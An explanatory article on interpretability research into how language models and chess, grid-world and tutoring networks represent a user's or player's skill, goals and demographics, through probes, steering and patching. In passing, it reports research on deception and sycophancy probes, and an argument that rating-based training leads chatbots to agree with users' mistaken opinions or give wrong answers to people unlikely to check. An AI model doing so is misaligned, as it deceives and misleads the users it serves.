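# Reading a user's expertise or intent from a language model's internal representations

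## What does it mean to read a user from a model's internal state?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts how a text will continue. A chatbot's reply depends on the question and on clues about who is asking. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the *user model* as the set of inferences that a language model makes about its user during their interaction. These inferences are seldom explicit in the reply, so researchers look for them in the numbers that the model computes between receiving the user's text and producing its own. From those numbers, they try to tell whether the person is a beginner or a specialist, what they want, or how old they are. The term "user model" also refers to the internal activity that encodes these inferences, provided that it shapes the replies.

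*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower, then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model quotes the rate against the euro. Had the user mentioned Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the model would have answered as if the user were in Japan. The user never said where they live, and the model's guess could easily be wrong, since tourists mention the Eiffel Tower too. Training on human writing rewards such guesses because a specialist and a beginner continue the same text differently.

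### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. For example, a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

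*Activations* are the numbers that a language model computes at each layer while it processes a text. Each token has a running vector, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. One part of the layer, called *attention*, brings in information from other tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and runs again.

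*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains in an introduction for non-experts that attention at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. The activations at the first word of a message therefore cannot reflect anything the user wrote after it, and the last token is the earliest point at which they could reflect the whole message. Each run also uses only the model's fixed weights and the text it is given, so a chatbot has to infer anything about its user from that text.

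### The linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Keller and Eisenmann compare probing to a neuroscience method in which researchers train a classifier to identify what information the brain is representing from a brain scan. The smallest unit of a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas anyone with an open model can record every activation exactly.

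Most probes are linear. They take a weighted sum of the activations and squeeze it into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector at one token and one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the probability of the label, say "this user is an expert". To train the probe, researchers collect conversations with known labels, run the model over each one and save h. They then adjust w and b until p is high for the experts and low for the novices, and test the probe on conversations held back from training. Training the probe does not change the language model. The conversations are often artificial. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), for example, uses 2,500 constructed dialogues in which invented users disclose their gender, race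 and social class.

Suppose a model had two numbers per token instead of 4,096, and a user's message produced h = (2, 1). The trained probe has weights w = (0.8, −0.3) and constant b = −0.5. The score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69. The probe's *reading*, the value it outputs for this user, is a 69% probability of expertise.

The weights w can also be pictured as an arrow in the space of activation vectors. The further an activation lies along the arrow, the higher its score. Such an arrow is called a *direction*, a vector in activation space along which a trait increases or decreases. Whether a model represents a given trait this way has to be tested. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find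 much better support for a weak version, on which some features are linear, than for the claim that all of them are. When a linear probe fails, the model may still store the information in a nonlinear form.

A probe may also have used the wrong tokens or the wrong layer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and for whether a conversation has high stakes. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For high stakes, on real conversations unlike the training data, a probe that averaged over all tokens scored 0.77, while the probes that used only the last token scored 0.69. For sycophancy, a last-token probe did best, scoring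 0.88 on arithmetic questions that it had not trained on. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this reversal to their data, because the sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed only near the end, so averaging weakened the signal. The best layer also varied: it was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. A person's expertise can show in one technical term or only gradually over a long exchange, so there is little reason to expect one token position or layer to be best for detecting it either.

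### Changing the activations

There is a simpler way to get a direction, which involves no fitting at all. Average the activations over the conversations with experts, average them over those with novices, and subtract:

d = μ(expert) − μ(novice)

If the two averages in the toy model were (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.0), this *difference-of-means* direction would be (1, −0.5), which is almost the same direction as the probe's weights. The two directions are often this close in real models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, it was 0.80. The two groups of examples overlapped more there, and the probe tilts its boundary to sort the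 overlapping cases, while the difference of means does not adjust for them.

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. In the toy example, adding −2w changes h = (2, 1) to (0.4, 1.6), which lowers the probe's score from 0.8 to −0.66 and the probability of expertise from 0.69 to 0.34. Moving against w lowers the probe's score in any model, even one whose output doesn't depend on the user's expertise. The experiment therefore has to check what the model writes next, for instance whether it now explains terms that it previously left unexplained.

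A direction that detects a property well may not steer it well. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the fitted probes detected deception and high stakes best on unfamiliar data, but the difference-of-means directions steered them best. For sycophancy the pattern was again reversed. Steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both sycophancy and high stakes, about ten layers before detection peaked. What counts as successful steering is also debatable. Steering often shifted the model's yes-or-no verdict on a transcript but hardly changed what the model wrote when it continued the conversation, and strong steering tended to make the text incoherent. Someone who steers "expertise" and then only asks the model how expert the user is hasn't tested whether steering changes how the model responds to that user.

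*Activation patching* replaces activations instead of adding to them. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activation at one layer and one token, then runs the second prompt with the saved activation in the corresponding place. If the output is now "Paris", the saved activation was enough to change the answer. If it is still "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. The same experiment works with a message from an expert and one from a novice, but the two need to be nearly identical because a patch carries over everything stored at that spot, including topic and tone.

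Some of the research uses two other tools. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, in the hope that people can interpret individual features. A *decoder* is a second language model that answers questions about the first model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this approach, and others have since used it to study what a chatbot infers about its user.

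### The trait, the belief and the wording

A cardiologist might type "whats a normal heart rate for a 70 yr old" to a chatbot on a phone. If the chatbot gently explains what a pulse is, and a probe on its activations classifies the user as a novice, the probe is wrong about the user's actual expertise, the *ground truth*, but right about the model's belief, in the thin sense of the trait that its replies presuppose. The message is also short and free of technical terms, which is typical of a novice, so a program that counted words and had no access to the model might have given the same answer.

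Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, try to read the model's belief about the user. They train on the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, with no outside labels. Choi and colleagues infer what they call a *revealed belief* from the model's replies to follow-up requests. On real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey, their decoder agreed with the participants' stated gender in 61% of cases and with the revealed belief in 73%. The first measure is more relevant to a tutoring company that wants to know its students' level, and the second to an auditor who wants to know why the cardiologist got a beginner's answer.

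Wording is harder to separate from belief, because the text is the model's only evidence about the user. For example, "My cardiologist mentioned beta blockers" and "I'm a cardiologist, asking about beta blockers" contain about the same amount of medical vocabulary, but a model that follows the sentences should distinguish the two users. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes judging every probe against what simple features of the input already predict. This *wording baseline* explains a good part of some well-known results.

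### Expertise, intent and demographic traits

*Expertise* is what a person can do in some subject. It changes slowly and does not transfer between subjects, so a surgeon may be a beginner at tax law. It is also different from sounding fluent. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) distinguishes a competent user, who can apply a model or concept accurately, from an expert, who also understands where it breaks down. *Intent* is what the person wants from this exchange, and it can change from one message to the next. A chemist may want a quick fact in the morning and a patient explanation for a student in the afternoon. *Demographic traits*, such as age, gender and income, describe who the person is, whatever they know or want.

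Much of the work on user models began with demographic attributes. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports linear directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in the residual streams of several open chatbots. Education is the closest of these to expertise, but it is a poor measure of it, since someone with a doctorate in history may know little about plumbing. Holmov and colleagues go further, with a list of thirteen attributes. These include whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial, whether the user wants the truth or confirmation, and whether their reasoning is simple, moderate or sophisticated, but not whether the user is skilled in a particular subject.

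The traits also differ in how researchers can check a reading against the person. They can get age from a survey, and skill from a test or a chess rating. For intent, they often have only what the person says they wanted, so a claim to have read intent correctly calls for closer scrutiny of where the labels came from.

### Decodable information and used information

A probe's success on held-out conversations is evidence that information about the user can be decoded from the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the output changes. Choi and colleagues therefore require that a candidate user model agree with the language model's behaviour and that editing it change that behaviour to match. An older test, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language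 Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, finds a direction with a probe, deletes it from the activations and measures how much the model's performance drops.

Deleting the direction a probe finds does not always change a model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three deletions, each in a different model, of a direction associated with giving way to the user. The probe with the lowest score, 0.632, was statistically significant, but deleting its direction left the model's behaviour unchanged. Deleting a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect. Deleting one that scored 0.778 cut the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold, but they show that a statistically significant probe may have found a direction that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

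*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a single probe for true and false statements. It used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that the probe weighted most and those to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. The top hundred features on each list had twelve in common. Deleting sixteen features from the overlap flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Deleting sixteen that only the probe weighted flipped 6%, and deleting sixteen random features flipped 1%.

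The gap can be wide for demographic information too. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B descriptions of survey respondents from different groups. At some places inside the model, the distances between groups correlated (up to 0.63) with how differently those groups answer real opinion polls. Yet replacing a respondent's entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. These respondents were described to the model and were not chatting with it, so the figure does not carry over directly to users.

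Interventions can mislead too. Steering a model strongly enough in any direction may change what it writes, which is why Holmov and colleagues also steered with random vectors of the same size. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the random vectors alone flipped 27% of its answers about the user. An intervention that has no effect is ambiguous as well, because a model may hold the same information in several layers, and deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

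## Do models trained to predict people's actions represent their skill and goals?

Weak and strong chess players choose different moves in the same position, so a program can predict a player's next move more accurately if it has information about the player's strength. Chess sites measure strength by *Elo rating*, a number they compute from each player's results. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a player rated 200 points above their opponent wins about 75% of the time. Online games come with both players' ratings, so researchers can check every reading of skill against the player's rating.

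### Why prediction rewards inference

Suppose the program sees the moves of a game but not the ratings. Its best prediction is an average over the skill levels that the player might have:

p(move | history) = Σₛ p(s | history) × p(move | s, position)

Here s runs over the skill levels. The first factor is how likely the player is to be of level s, given the game so far. The second is how often a player of that level would choose the move in this position. Even a program that had the exact move frequencies for every level would predict less accurately if it ignored the first factor.

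Take a world with two kinds of player, equally common: novices, who blunder on 20% of their moves, and experts, who blunder on 5%. Before the player has moved, the chance of a blunder is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. Now the player blunders. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this is a novice rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.80

and the predicted chance of another blunder rises to 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.17. A clean move is much weaker evidence, because both groups play clean moves most of the time. It would take about eight of them to bring the odds back to even.

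In real chess, knowing a player's rating improves move prediction only modestly. The original Maia, which predicts human moves, consists of nine separate networks, each trained on players of one rating level. Tang and colleagues found that for players rated above 2000, the network for level 1100 predicted 45.9% of moves and the one for level 1900 predicted 53.2%. For players rated up to 1600, the 1100 network did better, with 51.5% against 48.5%. But the network for level 1500 came within 2.5 percentage points of the better of these two in both groups, so a predictor that always assumed an average player would lose little accuracy.

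The formula describes what an ideal predictor outputs, but a network could match that output without computing "probability of novice". In the two-player world, that probability depends only on how many blunders and clean moves the player has made, so the network could keep those two counts instead. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyzes the same situation with coins of unknown bias, where all sequences of a given length with the same number of heads lead to the same prediction for the next toss.

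Some evidence suggests that transformers compute such probabilities in a form that a linear probe can find. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from artificial processes with a few hidden states. For each sequence, they could calculate the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. In one process, these probabilities form a fractal when plotted, and a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of activations and probabilities, the map's outputs collapsed to a single point.

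In another of their processes, several different beliefs about the hidden state lead to the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented those beliefs differently. Distances between its activations matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers to see this, because the final layer did not preserve the distinctions. The result is a reason to look for skill in a chess model, but it doesn't guarantee that skill is represented there, because human players are far more complex than a process with a handful of states.

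### Karvonen's chess model

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examined this question, and most later work on it starts from that paper's results. Karvonen trained two GPT-style models from random weights on 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Each game was a string in ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which the models learned to predict one character at a time. They were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

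The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so it was not reciting games. Linear probes on its activations identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy.

To test for skill, Karvonen trained probes to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. The first probe predicted the rating as a number and was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most ratings in the data lay between 1550 and 1900, so even a guess near the middle would usually be close. Karvonen then dropped the middle of the range and trained probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The best probe was right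 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained copies of the two networks.

An untrained network has the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still depend on the input, because the network randomly scrambles the characters so far into 512 numbers, and a linear probe can extract a fair amount of information from them. The 69.3% is therefore roughly the accuracy a probe can reach from the game text before the network has learned anything. Training added another 21 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show what the network learned that produced the gain. Karvonen could not explain why the skill probes on the untrained networks became more accurate at deeper layers.

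In the trained models, the skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board probes peaked about three quarters of the way up, at layer 6 in the smaller model and layer 12 in the larger one. Karvonen guesses that the model works out the board and some candidate moves in parallel with estimating skill, then uses that estimate to help pick among the candidates.

Karvonen tested that influence by steering. The *skill vector* was the difference between the model's mean activations on 2,000 high-skill games and on 2,000 low-skill games. Each model then played 5,000 games per condition against Stockfish at its weakest setting. Half of the conditions started from the normal position and half from a board after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

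| Model and starting board | Unmodified | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops in the last column are large, but they are weak evidence because many kinds of disturbance can make a chess program play worse. Karvonen required the steered models to keep making legal moves at least 98% of the time, which rules out the crudest damage. The gains are better evidence, because a random disturbance should seldom improve play. They are small from the normal starting position, perhaps because players in the training games had an average rating of 1,690, already above the model's own level. After random moves, the vector multiplied the larger model's win rate by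 2.6. Karvonen doesn't report steering with random vectors of the same size, the control that Holmov and colleagues used on chat models, so it is uncertain how much of the smaller gains is specific to this direction.

### The player or the moves so far?

Karvonen thinks the skill vector helps so much after random moves because the model treats a game full of terrible moves as a game between weak players, and so predicts more terrible moves. The vector cancels this effect, and the model plays closer to its ability. To check this explanation, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

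This supports the explanation, but it also complicates the claim that the probe reads the player's skill. A random number generator made those 20 moves, not a weak player. The probe's output depended on how the moves looked, which correlates with rating in ordinary games.

The model may estimate how strong the players are, in which case random moves are misleading evidence, like a tourist's mention of the Eiffel Tower. Or it may keep a running measure of how good the moves have been, which predicts the rating only because strong players make better moves. These were the same thing in the two-player world above, but they can differ in real games. If a grandmaster plays a difficult opening that beginners don't know, then blunders twice, the model should still represent the player as strong if it estimates skill, but as weak if it scores moves.

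A direct test would predict a player's rating from an engine's scores of the moves so far, then check whether the model's activations predict it better than those scores alone. Karvonen reports no such comparison, although the tools for it exist. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) estimates players' strength from the outputs of the nine original Maia networks and strong engines, without reading activations. If a player's moves are more probable under the network for level 1800 than under the one for 1200, the player is probably nearer 1800. This calculates the first factor of the mixture formula explicitly. The paper also notes that scoring moves by how much they change the chance of winning can mislead, because a terrible mistake barely changes that chance when the game is already decided.

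It is also unclear whose skill the probe measures. Karvonen trained it on White's rating, but by turn 25 the activations reflect both players' moves. Games between players of very different strength are relatively rare online, and Tang and colleagues had to oversample them to train their own model. A probe that measured the general level of the game would therefore predict White's rating almost as well as one that measured White's skill alone. Testing the probe on games between players rated 1500 and 2100 would help distinguish these possibilities.

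Karvonen's results show that a model trained only to predict moves can detect the level of play, and that changing its activations along one direction raises or lowers the quality of its later moves. I would call that a representation of skill only loosely until someone has run the comparison with move quality.

### Models that receive the rating as an input

Most programs that imitate human chess players don't have to infer skill, because their designers supply the rating. Maia-2, the successor to the nine separate networks, is a single network with 11 rating bands. It learns a vector for each band and adds the player's and opponent's vectors in its attention layers. It receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it has almost nothing to infer skill from. A probe for the player's rating would mostly recover the rating supplied as input.

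Maia-2 receives the players' skill levels as input, so its success is no evidence that a network can infer them. It can show how a network uses a skill level it is given. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's skill band altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's band altered it in up to 6%.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether Maia-2, when imitating a beginner, represents the board less accurately or represents it just as well but doesn't act on it. They defined 172 concepts that a simple program can compute from the position, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces, or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating setting. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across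 settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest.

The moves, meanwhile, changed a great deal. Jiao and colleagues used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest skill setting but plays the best move at some higher one. They froze the rest of the network and retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move, training a separate one for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest band, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Output layers trained only on activations from the highest setting reached 80.0% in that band. Amplifying concept-related features found with a sparse autoencoder raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The activations at the beginner setting evidently still contained the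 information needed to choose the better move.

Maia-2's design makes part of this striking result unsurprising. The network first processes the board with layers that receive no rating, so the features they produce are identical at every setting. Only two transformer blocks follow, and they would have had to erase information already present for the probes to fail at the beginner setting.

The choice of concepts also matters, because all 172 are facts about the current board, and Jiao and colleagues left out anything that requires looking ahead. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, they found it easier to decode at higher rating settings, and harder to decode after the rating entered the network than before. So at the beginner setting, the network may well lose some information about who is winning but still keep the location of the threats.

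The retraining also did not uncover a player that was strong overall. Each new output layer learned from positions in which one known concept called for action. The new layers did worse than the original on positions about other concepts in every band but the lowest. Jiao and colleagues also caution that the original output layer receives no rating input of its own, so repairing the moves by retraining that layer doesn't locate the mechanism that weakened them.

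Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examines more directly how a newer model, Maia-3, uses the rating, which it also takes as an input. Litman disabled the model's 128 attention heads one at a time, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. As the rating rose, the effect shifted to heads deeper in the network. The average shift was 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and a little over 0.5 for the same attack by other pieces. One early head had about the same effect at every rating, while the effect of two later heads grew four to eight times, reaching a combined 30% of the total for knights.

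Blunders also moved deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even as they became less probable, so greater confidence in good moves does not explain the shift. Litman's findings fit those on Maia-2 fairly well, in that a higher rating adds computation that acts on features the network has at every setting. The main experiments cover one model with 23 million parameters.

Allie, a chess program by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, receives both kinds of evidence. Like Karvonen's models it reads the moves of the game in order, but two extra tokens at the start carry the players' ratings. Each is a blend of a learned "weak" vector, for a rating of 500, and a learned "strong" one, for 3000:

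e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

Allie, a chess model, represents a player's rating as a mix of a weak vector and a strong one, so a player rated 1500 gets 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one. Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves, against 51.6% for the original Maia networks. In a trial of 7,483 games against people, the version that spent the most search time on positions where a human would think longest came within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average. Without search, the gap was 127 points.

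Allie receives both a player's rating and the moves so far, so it could represent that someone rated 1800 is playing below that level. Zhang and colleagues evaluated Allie's play, but there seems to be no published probe of its activations. An experiment could compare the influence of stated and demonstrated skill by giving Allie the same moves with a rating of 1000 and then of 2500, and measuring how quickly a run of blunders overrides the high rating.

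### Goals in a network that watches agents

Chess is a poor place to study goals because nearly every player wants to win. The clearest evidence on goals comes from an older experiment with artificial agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the actions of agents moving around an 11 × 11 grid with walls and four objects. Each agent had fixed preferences among the objects and planned the best route given those preferences. ToMnet compressed snapshots of an agent's behaviour in earlier grids into a short vector, then used the vector to predict the agent's behaviour in a new grid.

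With a vector of only two numbers per agent, the researchers could plot 100 agents. Agents with the same favourite object clustered together, and agents that ToMnet had not yet observed lay in the middle. The clusters appeared even when the network was trained only to predict the next step, with no labels for goals. In a simpler test with agents that moved at random with fixed probabilities, ToMnet's predictions came close to those given by Bayes' rule.

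ToMnet also learned to take effort into account. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of the agents a high penalty per step, so these agents usually took the nearest object. When an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere in the grid. When an agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, because the agent could have preferred that object or just been avoiding extra steps. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot for a quick answer could prefer short answers or just want to save effort.

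ToMnet's vectors were harder to read when the agents were themselves trained neural networks. Two numbers were too few for good predictions, and an eight-number vector showed no visible structure until the researchers penalised the amount of information in it. Two of its numbers then separated three types of agent, and two more separated their favourite objects. The vector also showed a distinction that the researchers had not known about, between agents that followed walls clockwise and agents that followed them anticlockwise. Setting the vector to the average for either group made ToMnet predict that group's behaviour.

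ToMnet's designers also made all information about an agent's past pass through one vector, so researchers knew where to look for the network's inference about the agent. A GPT-style model has no such vector, so a researcher has to search every layer and token. A preference among four objects is also far simpler than what a person wants from a conversation.

### Students and computer users

Tutoring software has long predicted whether a student will answer the next question correctly, a task called *knowledge tracing*. *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) describes the classic Bayesian version, which assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered each skill. This version uses four probabilities: that the student has mastered the skill at the start, that they learn it during an exercise, that they guess correctly without it, and that they slip despite having it. Guesses and slips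 correspond to the blunder rates in the chess example. The designers built the estimate of the student's skill into the model, so reading it doesn't require a probe.

*Deep knowledge tracing* replaces those probabilities with a recurrent network, which reads the student's answers one at a time and updates an internal state. In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, Ding and Larson (2021) examined this state by simulating a student who answers 100 questions in a row correctly, all on one skill, and repeated the simulation for three skills. The activations started in different places but ended at nearly the same point, and after 20 correct answers on any one skill the network predicted correct answers on most of the others. Ding and Larson concluded that the network had learned something like general ability, which is of little help to a tutor choosing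 between more fractions and more geometry.

The network's predictions also depended heavily on recent answers. Ding and Larson reordered the data so that questions on different skills alternated more, while keeping the order within each skill. On one widely used dataset, the network's score fell from 0.82 to 0.72, where 0.5 is again chance. This resembles the doubt about Karvonen's probe, since a network that mainly tracks whether the last few answers were correct can predict the next one quite well without a stable representation of the student.

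They also tested a network with random recurrent weights, training only its output layer. It scored 0.79 on the same dataset, compared with 0.82 for the fully trained network and 0.63 for the Bayesian model. Training the rest of the network therefore made very little difference, whereas training made a large difference in Karvonen's work, though the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (2025) still lists deep knowledge tracing as a method without an immediate interpretation.

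Richer records of students' work may give better results. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025) compares a model trained on the successive versions of students' programs with one trained only on the last version. Both learn a vector for each student, and probes on these vectors predicted measures of programming style and ability better than probes on shuffled vectors did. The model trained on successive versions did better on every measure except the year of the work. Its information about students is partly given and partly inferred, because it receives each student's identity as an input and learns from the student's work what to associate with that identity.

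Some models now predict people's actions across everything they do on a device. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, and trained a model called LongNAP to predict what each person would do next. A language model scored each predicted sequence of actions from 0 to 1 for similarity to the real one. Of all the predictions, 17.1% scored at least 0.5, compared with 26% of those LongNAP was most confident about.

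LongNAP writes its guesses about the user as text, for example that a researcher who has just opened harsh reviews will message their coauthors to divide up the work. It stores these notes and retrieves them when a similar situation comes up. The notes may not match what the model's activations contain, and there seems to be no published attempt to probe the activations, so it is unknown whether the network represents its user's goals or only habits, such as opening Slack after email.

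## Do chat models hold a picture of the person they are talking to?

Chat models have a second reason to infer things about their users. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's ratings of its replies. Choi and colleagues, of the research lab Transluce, argue that this leads models to tailor replies to the person who will judge them. This can help, as when a model explains a medical term to someone who doesn't know it. But a model can also get a good rating by agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, or by giving a wrong answer to someone unlikely to check it.

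Chat logs, unlike records of online chess games, seldom include reliable information about the user, so researchers have often made up users and had a chatbot play them.

### Four traits in Llama-2-Chat

In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Harvard trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, to predict its users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played the users in 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait. The categories were coarse, with three levels of socioeconomic status and four age groups. The researchers dropped a non-binary gender category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. A probe trained on role-played conversations can learn the stereotypes of the model that played the roles.

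The group trained two kinds of probe. For the *reading probes*, they added a prompt about the user after the conversation and recorded the activations there. These probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. For the *control probes*, which they used for steering, they recorded the activations without that prompt. These were right 91% to 96% of the time. The control probes are better evidence about ordinary conversation, since a question about the user's age may cause the model to compute an age when it otherwise would not. Garg has since objected that accuracies like these cannot establish that the model has a user model, because the wording of the invented conversations reveals much about the user.

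In a talk, Viégas (2024), a member of the Harvard group, called this problem the question of "a world model or a word model" and illustrated it with the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The socioeconomic probe classified the sender as wealthy. It could have done so even if the chat model had no model of the user, because the word "Rolls-Royce" is associated with wealth.

### From the user's words to the reply

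Chen and colleagues addressed this question in 2025 with a *causal mediation analysis*, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. The user's wealth might affect the reply through the user model, or the word "Rolls-Royce" might make other expensive brands more probable whoever the user is.

Chen and colleagues first used probes to measure how traits in the input shift the activations. They then kept the input fixed, moved the activations along the probe's direction, and measured how the replies to 120 requests changed. In every model they tested, the replies changed markedly, and in the same way as when they stated the trait in the prompt. As they gradually increased the model's representation of socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested also changed gradually.

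Random damage to the activations is unlikely to reproduce the effect of telling the model that its user is rich, so this is good evidence that the model's representation of the user can affect its replies. It is less clear how much of the effect of real messages depends on that representation, because steering can push the activations further than any real message would. One could test this by giving the model the Rolls-Royce message, holding the activations along the wealth direction at their usual value, and measuring how much of the message's effect on the reply remains.

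Without further training, the probes also worked on some human writing, predicting Reddit users' self-reported gender from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. But Reddit comments can mention a husband or a pregnancy outright, so the result doesn't settle Viégas's question.

Holmov and colleagues had much less success with a cruder kind of artificial data. They put a greeting and an explicit cue about the user in front of unrelated tasks, trained probes on the result, and tested them on natural conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' score (macro-F1, which weights all categories equally and has a maximum of 1) fell from 0.99 on the artificial data to 0.43 on the natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the artificial data. Some of the drop may come from a change of labels, because the artificial data used the stated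 trait as its label, while the natural conversations used the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. Even so, a near-perfect score on stated traits poorly predicts how a probe will do when users don't describe themselves.

### What the replies presuppose

Choi and colleagues use the model's replies instead. To find out what nationality a model assumes without asking it about the user directly, they add a follow-up message to the conversation, such as "Where can I go to renew my driver's license?" A reply that directs the user to an office in Tokyo presupposes that the user lives in Japan.

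They sample several replies and have another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, choose from a list which value of the trait each reply assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. The judge repeats this with the options in different orders, because their order can affect its choice. The revealed belief is the average:

p(a) = mean, over replies and option orders, of the judge's probability for value a

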